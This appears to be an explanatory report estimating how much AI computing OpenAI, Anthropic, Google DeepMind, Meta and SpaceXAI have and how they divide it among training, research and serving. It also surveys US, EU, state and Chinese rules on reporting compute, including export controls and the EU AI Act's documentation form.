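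Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, but OpenAI estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data center power by the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the difference: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, it uses cheaper chips made for Amazon and Google, and the companies may define their costs differently. OpenAI's estimate could also be wrong.

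A company can pay very different prices for computing within a few months. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing on short-term contracts, about half of its computing spending that quarter, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The company described this capacity as significantly more expensive than capacity under multi-year agreements. Its computing spending rose by about three-quarters from the second quarter to the third, but because of the higher prices, its usable throughput almost certainly rose by less.

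At $2 an hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 H100s for a year. The next table uses that price to convert the spending figures above into chips, which gives a rough idea of the size of each activity. The last column divides the chips' peak 8-bit throughput by the brain reference figure.

| Activity | Spending | H100s, average over the period | Peak ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI final runs, 2024 | $0.48 billion | 27,000 | 54,000 |
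| OpenAI inference, 2024 | $1.8 billion | 103,000 | 200,000 |
| OpenAI research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 285,000 | 560,000 |
| Anthropic paying customers, first half of 2026 | at most $2.38 billion | 270,000 | 540,000 |
| Anthropic training, research and internal use, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | 680,000 | 1.35 million |

The averages don't show how developers concentrate their chips. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 on more than 27,000 H100s at once, but only for a few months. The figures for Anthropic could be off by a factor of two, since it mostly uses different chips and pays different prices. Actual throughput was much lower than the peak, perhaps a fifth for training and less for serving. But even at a tenth of the peak, each activity in the table would still run at thousands of times 10^15 FLOP/s.

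### How much serving there is

ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by August 2026, according to Sacra, and most of them pay nothing. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports about 50 million subscribers among more than 900 million weekly users earlier in 2026. If OpenAI spent about $4 billion on free users in 2025, each cost it around $5. The actual average was probably somewhat higher, because ChatGPT had fewer users for most of 2025.

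Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users accounted for 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference spending in 2025. At Anthropic, their share was at most about a fifth in the first half of 2026. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. Sacra reports that about 11,900 customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, provided 74% of its revenue over the twelve months to September, and about 40 million smaller customers provided the rest.

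Anthropic charges for most of this work by the token. It earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from usage-based charges in the first nine months of 2026, and the rest from subscriptions. Its prices in the autumn ranged from $2 per million tokens of input for the mid-sized Sonnet 5.5 to $50 per million tokens of output for Fable 5.1, with discounts for repeated input.

These figures allow a very rough estimate of how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers who pay by use. If they paid an average of $5 per million:

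$26.3 billion ÷ $5 per million tokens ≈ 5 × 10^15 tokens

A total of 5 × 10^15 tokens is more than 300 times the amount of text in Llama 3's training data. An average price of $1 would mean five times as many tokens, and a price of $20 would mean a quarter as many. On a model the size of the largest Llama 3, processing 5 × 10^15 tokens would take about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4's training run. The actual computation could be far lower, because chips can reuse stored results for repeated input. The estimate is also uncertain because Anthropic does not publish the size of its models.

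Demand for tokens appears to be growing faster than the capacity to produce them. Bogaart and colleagues report a mid-2026 estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that the number of tokens the world's chips could serve was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold, but they caution that the two are hard to compare directly. Anthropic's unmet demand and expensive short-term contracts are consistent with such a gap.

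Agents are one reason for the growth in demand. A chatbot usually gives a single answer to a question. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, may read a customer's files, edit them, run tests and try again, and each step requires another request to the model. Sacra notes that customers' spending can rise as they delegate longer and harder tasks, even if the number of users stays the same. Customers also use Claude to analyze spreadsheets, review contracts and prepare presentations.

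Video takes much more computing per request than text, but it has been a small part of the total. OpenAI's Sora 2 was generating almost seven million videos a day in November 2025. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that it had made about 330 million by the time they wrote, at a cost of roughly $250 million, about 3% of OpenAI's inference spending that year. OpenAI shut Sora down in 2026.

Revenue can be a poor guide to how customers use the models. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were violating its usage policy or commercial terms.

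## How cloud providers and parent companies divide their computing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, while Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs share their parent companies' chips with advertising, search and other businesses. The total computing a company owns is therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier developer can use. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much computing five developers had available for research, training and serving combined at the end of 2025.

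| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Peak ÷ 10^15 FLOP/s | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 3.4 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 3.1 million | Google's chips and a partly guessed split |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.4 million | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.0 million | Meta's chips and a guessed split |
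| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.2 million | Chip counts at two sites |

The central figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) are medians from models that draw each uncertain input at random many times and combine the results. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most computing. Anthropic almost certainly had much less than OpenAI.

### OpenAI: from gigawatts to chips

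OpenAI's total computing capacity was 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025, according to *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* by its chief financial officer (Friar, 2026).

Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and adjusts the last one for rounding, for the small chance that OpenAI meant whole-facility power, and for possible errors in OpenAI's count. The adjustments nearly cancel out, and the resulting median is 1,950 MW of IT power (interval 1,441 to 2,291 MW).

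Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on contracts that last several years, so Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales, after a delay for installation. Suppose Nvidia sold a million H100s that need 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s that need 1,000 watts each. H100s would then account for 60% of the power. If OpenAI added 100 MW that year, Epoch AI would assign 60 MW to H100s and 40 MW to A100s, enough for 40,000 of each.

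Repeating this for each year's additions gives an average of about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt:

1,950 MW × 890 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 1.74 million H100-equivalents

That average is between the figures for H100s (690) and GB200 systems (about 1,200), as expected for a fleet that contained both. The same method gives 103,000 H100-equivalents for the end of 2023 and 386,000 for the end of 2024. OpenAI's electrical power grew 9.5-fold in two years, but its computing capacity grew more, about 17-fold, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

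OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check that does not use the power figures. Epoch AI took the reported bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025, estimated the spending rate at the end of each year, and divided it by rental prices at the time. This gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

The implied price is reasonable. If spending grew at a steady exponential rate, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025:

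$24 billion ÷ (1.64 million × 8,760 hours) ≈ $1.70 per H100-equivalent hour

SemiAnalysis's survey of long contracts in August 2025 implies prices of $1.30 to $1.60. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024. The estimate from spending is 506,000 H100-equivalents and the estimate from power is 384,000, though their intervals overlap.

The largest remaining risk is that OpenAI's "1.9 GW" counted the power of whole buildings, in which case OpenAI could have had little more than 1 million H100-equivalents. The spending check makes that less likely but does not rule it out, since the bottom of its interval is 1.14 million.

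### Anthropic: a competitor's estimate

Anthropic had published no comparable power figure for 2025. The best available number comes from a memo to OpenAI's investors, which Bloomberg obtained. In the memo, OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 GW and itself at 1.9 GW (Tangermann, *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*). OpenAI was using the comparison to argue that it was ahead, so it had a reason to choose a low figure for Anthropic. Epoch AI gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW for Anthropic.

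It assumes that Amazon's Trainium2 chips used about half of Anthropic's power, at 754 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and that Nvidia chips and Google's TPUs used the rest, at about 977. This gives:

1,377 MW × 865 H100-equivalents per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100-equivalents

The assumed share of Trainium2 makes little difference. Raising it from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

Site data also support a figure of around a million H100-equivalents for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, had 470,000 at the end of 2025. A site in Mississippi that Anthropic probably also used had about 200,000. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere.

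### Google: one disclosed share and two guesses

Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine-learning computing would serve Google Cloud in 2025, and the company expected just over half in 2026. Google didn't say whether it was measuring power, money or throughput.

Google Cloud, which gets half of Google's computing, rents chips to companies such as Anthropic but also sells businesses access to Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models. The other half goes to DeepMind's research and the Gemini models that consumers use, along with advertising, maps, translation and self-driving cars. Epoch AI therefore had to estimate DeepMind's share of each half.

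| Input | Central value | 90% interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips Google owns, H100-equivalents | 1.23 million | 0.95–1.58 million | Estimated from sales |
| TPUs Google owns, H100-equivalents | 3.73 million | 3.07–4.55 million | Estimated from sales |
| Share of chips already running | 69% | 55–88% | Assumed installation time |
| Google Cloud's share | 50% | 45–55% | Disclosed |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20–61% | Guess from indirect evidence |
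| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40–81% | Guess from indirect evidence |

The calculation is a weighted average of the last two shares, multiplied by the number of chips running:

0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

46% × 3.42 million ≈ 1.58 million H100-equivalents

The interval for DeepMind's overall share is 32% to 67%. Multiplying out the central values gives a rough map of Google's whole fleet, in H100-equivalents:

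| | DeepMind's work and models | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | 0.60 million | 1.11 million |
| Rest of Google | 0.97 million | 0.74 million |

Epoch AI bases its estimate for the cloud half on Google's competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI sold more AI to businesses than Google did, and Anthropic probably used less than a million H100-equivalents for all its serving. Gemini's business customers are therefore unlikely to have needed more than a million of the 1.6 to 2 million in the cloud half. This sets a loose maximum, but the 35% figure is still a guess.

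Google's accounts are the main evidence for the other half. "Alphabet-level activities", a category that is mostly shared AI research, cost $16.76 billion in 2025. That is close to OpenAI's R&D expenses of about $19 billion, and OpenAI used roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents for research. Google pays less for its computing, so its money could buy more. Epoch AI concludes that DeepMind may have used about a million H100-equivalents for research alone, but calls the evidence weak because the category also includes salaries, data and some legal costs.

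SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's computing. Training is not part of Google Cloud, so it would take up 80% of the half that Cloud doesn't use. That would leave 20% of that half for consumer Gemini, advertising and everything else, which seems too little for a company whose advertising business is about as large as Meta's. Either the 40% is too high or the two companies measure computing differently.

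### Meta: recommender systems against the AI lab

Meta has no cloud business, so its fleet had two main uses in 2025: Meta Superintelligence Labs and the recommender systems for Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates that Meta owned 2.31 million H100-equivalents and that 74% of them were running:

2.31 million × 74% × 52% ≈ 0.89 million H100-equivalents

Chips rented from cloud companies add roughly 0.1 million. Epoch estimates the lab's share at 52%, with an interval of 33% to 81%. Meta has not disclosed the share.

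Companies like Meta have strong reasons to use their chips for recommender systems. Meta's newer recommenders are large transformers, the type of neural network used in language models, and it trains them on thousands of chips. It makes trillions of AI-powered recommendations a day. According to Epoch AI, Meta credits AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Its advertising business earns more than $200 billion a year, so even a small improvement can pay for a lot of computing.

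In early 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommender systems. This does not establish that recommender systems would receive most of the AI spending, because the core business also includes spending unrelated to AI. Suppose 70% of capital spending was for AI and 51% was for the core business, including all of the 30% unrelated to AI. That would leave 21% for recommender systems, which is 30% of the AI spending (21/70).

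Two outside estimates are closer to an even split. Industry commentators said on a podcast in mid-2025 that recommender systems used 50% to 60% of Meta's chips, and SemiAnalysis assigned about half of the computing Meta added in 2025 to the lab. Epoch AI calls its own range rough and "vibe-sy". During 2025, Meta also hired heavily for the lab, and Mark Zuckerberg promised its researchers more computing per person than any competitor offered, so a mid-2025 estimate of the lab's share may be too low for December.

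Meta has also signed contracts to rent chips from CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, together worth around $7–8 billion a year. Hardly any of this capacity was running at first. CoreWeave's revenue was about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each accounted for more than 10%. Meta was therefore paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, roughly a third of the full rate under their contract.

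### Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle

These three companies rent chips to AI developers. Microsoft and Amazon also host developers' models for their own cloud customers and train models themselves. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of the two companies' in-house efforts, which seem less mature than Google's or Meta's.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier, received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Even if that cost included the $2.6 billion of revenue OpenAI shared with Microsoft, Microsoft received about 70% of the remaining cost, so it probably did most of the computing that served OpenAI's users. Some of the chips it used may belong to other companies, since Microsoft almost certainly provided 72% of CoreWeave's revenue that year.

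Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers. By Epoch AI's high estimate, this took about 440,000 H100-equivalents, or 14% to 17% of the chips Microsoft owned. OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from these products but has received none since the companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

The best evidence for Amazon covers its Trainium2 chips. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of them by early 2026, which would need about 1.2 GW of IT power. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, as Epoch AI assumes, Anthropic was using about 58% of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, or roughly a quarter of all Amazon's AI computing. How Amazon uses its Nvidia chips is much less clear.

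Epoch AI estimates that cloud companies' platforms brought in 20% to 25% of the revenue from Anthropic's models in 2025. In the first half of 2026, almost half of Anthropic's revenue came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). A growing number of the chips that run Claude are therefore in systems that a cloud company operates and sells under its own name.

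Oracle mainly rents out its AI computing. It supplied the 20,000 H100s that xAI used to train Grok 2, and it has agreed to develop 4.5 GW of data centers with OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* reports that OpenAI had wanted to build its own sites, but lenders offered much better terms when a company with stronger credit, such as Oracle, signed the lease. Oracle had about 250,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene by September 2025, roughly a quarter of what it owned at the end of that year. Public evidence does not show how Oracle divided the rest among its customers.

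### Colossus: a competitor as tenant

SpaceX built the two Colossus sites for its own AI division and then began renting computing capacity there to others. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI had about 554,000 H100-equivalents at the two sites and perhaps 61,000 elsewhere. Epoch AI's methodology page gives a slightly higher total of 635,000 because it allows for a one-in-three chance that part of the second phase of Colossus 2 was already running.

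In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Under the terms in SpaceX's S-1, quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments in the first two months, and either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 at the time.

SpaceX and the press have given different reasons for the deal. International Business Times UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* reports that Elon Musk said his company did not need all the capacity, and that the S-1 describes the remainder as sufficient for SpaceX's own models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had technical trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers, including communication delays and mismatched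 chips. Both reasons could be true, since a site that is hard to use as part of a larger cluster can still serve a tenant that runs separate jobs on it.

The agreement soon grew. Anthropic's S-1, published in October, gives a price of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers the full capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX expected to do so in December. The earliest dates for giving notice also changed. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either company could have ended the deal by early November 2026 under the June terms. Under the October terms, the two agreements run until at least April and May 2027.

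Neither price comes with a total number of chips, but another SpaceX contract allows a rough conversion. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, probably Blackwells, which Epoch AI counts as about 280,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $3,300 a month for each H100-equivalent. At the same price, Anthropic's payments would rent:

$1.25 billion ÷ $3,300 ≈ 380,000 H100-equivalents

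$3.1 billion ÷ $3,300 ≈ 940,000 H100-equivalents

The first result fits the original deal, since Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents and the rest would come from Colossus 2. The second is more than half of the 1.75 million H100-equivalents at the two sites in late November. Anthropic may therefore be about to use more of Colossus than SpaceXAI does, unless SpaceX expands the sites quickly or Anthropic pays a much higher price than Google does. SpaceX also rents chips to the startup Reflection AI for $150 million a month.

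### The five developers' share of the world's chips

The central estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s at 8 bits. The developers' share of the world's running chips depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were already running.

The table adjusts Google's and Meta's fleets using the range of installation times in Epoch AI's models, because a longer installation time reduces the number of chips running at both companies as well as the total. Dividing 6.1 million by each possible total would therefore be slightly wrong.

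| Time from sale to operation | Running worldwide | Five developers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 million | 7.1 million | 36% |
| One quarter | 16 million | 6.1 million | 38% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 5.6 million | 47% |

The last share may be a little too high, since a longer delay would also mean that OpenAI and Anthropic had fewer of the newest chips. In May 2026, before it built its full models, Epoch AI likewise concluded that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI computing. It estimated OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. Counting the chips that cloud companies use to host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would add at most about 5 percentage points.

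The estimates for individual developers add more uncertainty than the installation time does. If all five developers were at the bottom of their intervals, their combined share of 16 million would be 27%, and if all were at the top, it would be 55%. Neither extreme is likely, because all five errors would have to be in the same direction.

With a one-quarter delay, almost 10 million running H100-equivalents were outside the five developers' fleets. Google and Meta used about 1.6 million of them for recommender systems and other internal purposes, by the central estimates above. No public estimate breaks down the other 8 million or so. Epoch AI suggests that they went to smaller developers of language models, companies that run models with freely available weights, and AI for images, video, biology and robotics. Chinese companies own perhaps a million.

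### Growth in 2026

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled. The developers' spending suggests their share kept rising in 2026, but higher prices make the increase look larger than it was.

Anthropic's spending on computing reached an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and has been growing about fourfold a year. World computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending was on short-term contracts. SpaceX's price to Google works out at about $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour, roughly three times the long-contract prices of 2025. If Anthropic paid a similar premium on its short-term contracts, fourfold growth in spending would mean only about 2.7-fold growth in throughput, slightly faster than world capacity.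 Newer chips that do more work per dollar would raise that figure.

The hyperscalers' capital spending is also growing faster than Epoch AI expected in May, when it forecast a rise of about 70% in 2026. By the third quarter it was $230 billion, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Part of this spending pays for chips that OpenAI and Anthropic will rent, so not all of it reduces the developers' share.

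Contracts for future capacity point to a larger increase. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had already secured more than the 10 GW of US capacity it had aimed for by 2029. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that OpenAI signed for 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon. Investors have lent about $50 billion for Anthropic's TPUs and the buildings to house them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes more than 1 GW of TPU systems, arriving in about 16 stages over just over a year, and five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT capacity. Much of this capacity will not start running until 2027 or later.

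In May, Epoch AI cited some outside forecasters who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026. At 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, a little above OpenAI's average a year earlier, the two would together have 10 to 12 million H100-equivalents. If new chips take one quarter to install, about 39 million will be running worldwide by then. The two companies' share would be 26% to 31%, up from 18% at the end of 2025. Construction delays could keep it lower. Tangermann cites reports that roughly half of the data centers due to open in the United States were late or canceled.

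## What governments require companies to report

Securities law makes some companies disclose their computing costs to investors. A government can also order companies to report how much computing they have and what they use it for. The United States began to require this in 2023 and stopped in January 2025. The European Union requires developers to record how they trained their models, but officials see most of these records only on request, and the public sees almost none.

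### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. In Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023), he directed the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster report its location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement applied to machines in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

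That threshold is 100,000 times the brain reference figure of 10^15 FLOP/s. The order did not specify a number format, as Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out, so the number of chips it meant was unclear:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8 bits

10^20 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits

Meta's 100,000-chip cluster of late 2024 was at twice the threshold by its 8-bit rating and just below it by its 16-bit rating.

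The order had a separate threshold for models, at 10^26 operations of training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. The cluster and model thresholds fit together well. At 20% utilisation, a cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s would take about two months to reach the model threshold:

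10^26 ÷ (0.2 × 10^20) = 5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 58 days

Biden's order also directed the department to propose a rule requiring US cloud providers to report which foreign customers trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed the rule in January 2024 but did not finalize it while the order was in force.

### The proposed reporting rule

In January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to developers of large models. That September, it proposed a rule that would have required companies to email BIS every quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations or cluster above 10^20 operations per second, including those planned for the next six months (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS.

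The proposal raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It specified peak throughput without sparsity but still did not give a number format. It also dropped the condition that a cluster be in one data center, so it could have covered a cluster that spanned several sites.

Most of the questions BIS listed were about how companies trained their models, who held the models' parameters, and how the models performed in safety tests. BIS listed no questions about how a company divided a cluster between research, training and serving, although it could have added more questions.

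BIS thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It proposed to keep their answers confidential under the Defense Production Act, which forbids publication unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. The public would therefore not have seen the size of any company's cluster. BIS could have checked the answers, because the act also allows officials to inspect a company's records and premises.

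President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before BIS issued a final rule. As of late 2026, no general federal requirement to report large clusters appears to have replaced it.

### Export controls

The US government still collects some information about computing abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a license before sending advanced chips to an overseas data center that supplies a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement has been in force since November 19, 2026.

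The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. An H100 therefore has the same score at 8 and 16 bits:

1,979 × 8 ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

This avoids the ambiguity in Biden's order. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, which have a combined peak of 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s at 8 bits, about a seventieth of the order's cluster threshold.

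The rule also adds a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters can ship without a license when the recipient is a US company, but they must then file monthly reports, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Data center operators will need to measure how much computing they supply to restricted companies and may have to ask about their customers' own customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). The US rule sets the limit at a "significant volume", which it doesn't define. An operator that crosses the limit after its chips arrive may need a license even if the chips never leave the building. Operators already supplying that much have until February 17, 2027 to obtain one.

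Much of this information goes to the chip supplier instead of the government. The supplier has to find out how an overseas data center checks its customers. If the data center's operator will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Exporters do not need the data-center license for computing that restricted companies use only for commercial recommender systems, but they must file a report to claim this exemption. A&O Shearman notes that systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software do not qualify. Analysts have to guess how Meta divides its chips between recommending and generating content. BIS asks for this kind of information in the exemption report, but only for a small part of the world's computing. A sale of chips within the United States is not an export,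 so the rule does not require SpaceX to report what it does at Colossus 2.

The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further. Some companies could have obtained approval to build data centers in many countries if they reported to BIS and kept at least 75% of their advanced chips in the United States and allied countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). To show that they met this threshold, they would have had to account for all their advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

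Malaysia may soon require data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that they would have to do so, The Vanguard USA reports.

### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. The *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code for meeting this duty, lists what to record and who may see it. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, gets the most detail.

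| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Businesses that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training, FLOP | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Length of training | Days and chip-days | Range, such as 1–3 months | No |
| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
| Computing used for a sample inference task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | No |
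| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | Range | Range |

The form does not ask for the size of the training cluster, but the AI Office could work out the average number of chips from the chip-days. The largest Llama 3 model, for example, took about 1.1 million H100-days over roughly 68 days of training:

1,100,000 chip-days ÷ 68 days ≈ 16,000 chips

With the FLOP total as well, officials could calculate utilisation.

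However, developers give the AI Office these figures only when it asks, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose. The AI Office can also request them on behalf of national authorities. Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information.

Developers may estimate the energy figure from the computing used. They can enter "N/A" if they cannot make an estimate because a cloud or hardware company withheld essential information. This could leave gaps for developers that rent their chips, such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Only the model's developer has this duty, not businesses that use the model, according to White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act*.

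Under a stricter rule for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that a model will reach it. Training the largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold but below the 10^26 threshold in Biden's order. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 exceeded both thresholds.

The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk" and tells the Commission to publish a list of models in that category. A listing would be weak evidence that a model exceeded that threshold, because the Commission can also add models for other reasons. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, but not how much computing or energy they used.

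### Energy reports for data centers

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive also requires individual data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report each year to a European database. The reports include each site's IT power, energy use, water use, and how much waste heat it reuses.

By Epoch AI's conversion, 500 kilowatts can power about 345 H100s, which have a combined peak of 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP/s at 8 bits. An AI data center can therefore be far below the US cluster threshold and still have to report to the EU.

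The regulation that set up the database in 2024 provides for publishing totals and averages for each country and for the whole EU, but keeps figures for individual sites confidential. The directive separately requires operators to publish information about their own sites, except for trade secrets.

Even the confidential reports would not show how much AI computing a site has, because they include a measure of server capacity but not the number of AI chips or the share used for training. A site full of a bank's ordinary servers could have the same reported power and energy use as one full of H100s.

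### US states and China

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. The largest must publish their safety policies, and all must report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims. Neither law requires developers to report the size or location of their clusters, or which customers use them.

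Texas collects information about power instead. Under a 2025 law, customers who ask for a grid connection of 75 MW or more must tell the utility about their backup generators and about similar requests elsewhere in the state. These disclosures help grid planners judge whether a project is real, but they don't cover the project's chips.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of some services offered to the public to register their algorithms and carry out a security assessment. The rules do not require reports on cluster size or customers. Chinese authorities also review the expected energy use of large construction projects, which can include data centers.

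### Reporting by training run or by cluster

A threshold for training runs singles out the models that take the most computing to train, but developers use most of their computing for other work. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took less than a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024. A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP/s and 20% utilisation could run about 630 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each in a year, all below both the US and EU thresholds. The AI Act also generally exempts research and testing on a model before its developer puts it on the market.

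Serving can involve more arithmetic than any known training run and still not count toward a training threshold. On the EU form, companies report inference compute only for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Generating that many tokens with a model the size of the largest Llama 3 would take about 8 × 10^16 FLOP. To calculate the total for serving, an official would also need to know how many tokens the company processed, which the form does not include.

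Reporting by cluster covers experiments and serving because it counts machines regardless of their use. But it does not show which activity took most of the machines' time, and it can miss a company that spreads a large amount of computing across smaller clusters, which is easy to do for serving. Ten separate sites with 40,000 H100s each would have a combined peak of 7.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 8 bits, yet none would reach the threshold in Biden's order.

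Cluster reports also may not identify who uses rented chips. The order applied to whoever "possessed" a cluster. For Stargate Abilene, that would most naturally mean Oracle, although OpenAI uses the site. Officials would need the tenants' names to connect the chips with a developer, and a record of chip-hours spent on experiments, final training runs and serving to learn how the tenants used them. None of these laws generally requires that record.

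### The dispute over disclosure

BIS argued in 2024 that the government needed to know how many companies could build powerful models, and how well those companies protected the models from theft. Confidential reports could meet that need, but they do much less for researchers, grid planners and voters, who cannot see the figures to check them. SDIA, an alliance that campaigns for sustainable digital infrastructure, calls the AI Act's energy duties for AI companies "meager". It objects, among other things, that developers who do not know how much energy a model used are allowed to estimate it from computing resources.

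Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. Competitors who knew how many chip-days a developer used to train a model could estimate what it cost and how efficient the training was. A list of clusters and their security measures would also help thieves and saboteurs, and BIS called the information it planned to collect "extremely sensitive".

The paperwork is a weaker objection. BIS expected its rule to take new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if shared among 15 companies. That is a trivial burden for businesses that spend billions of dollars on computing.

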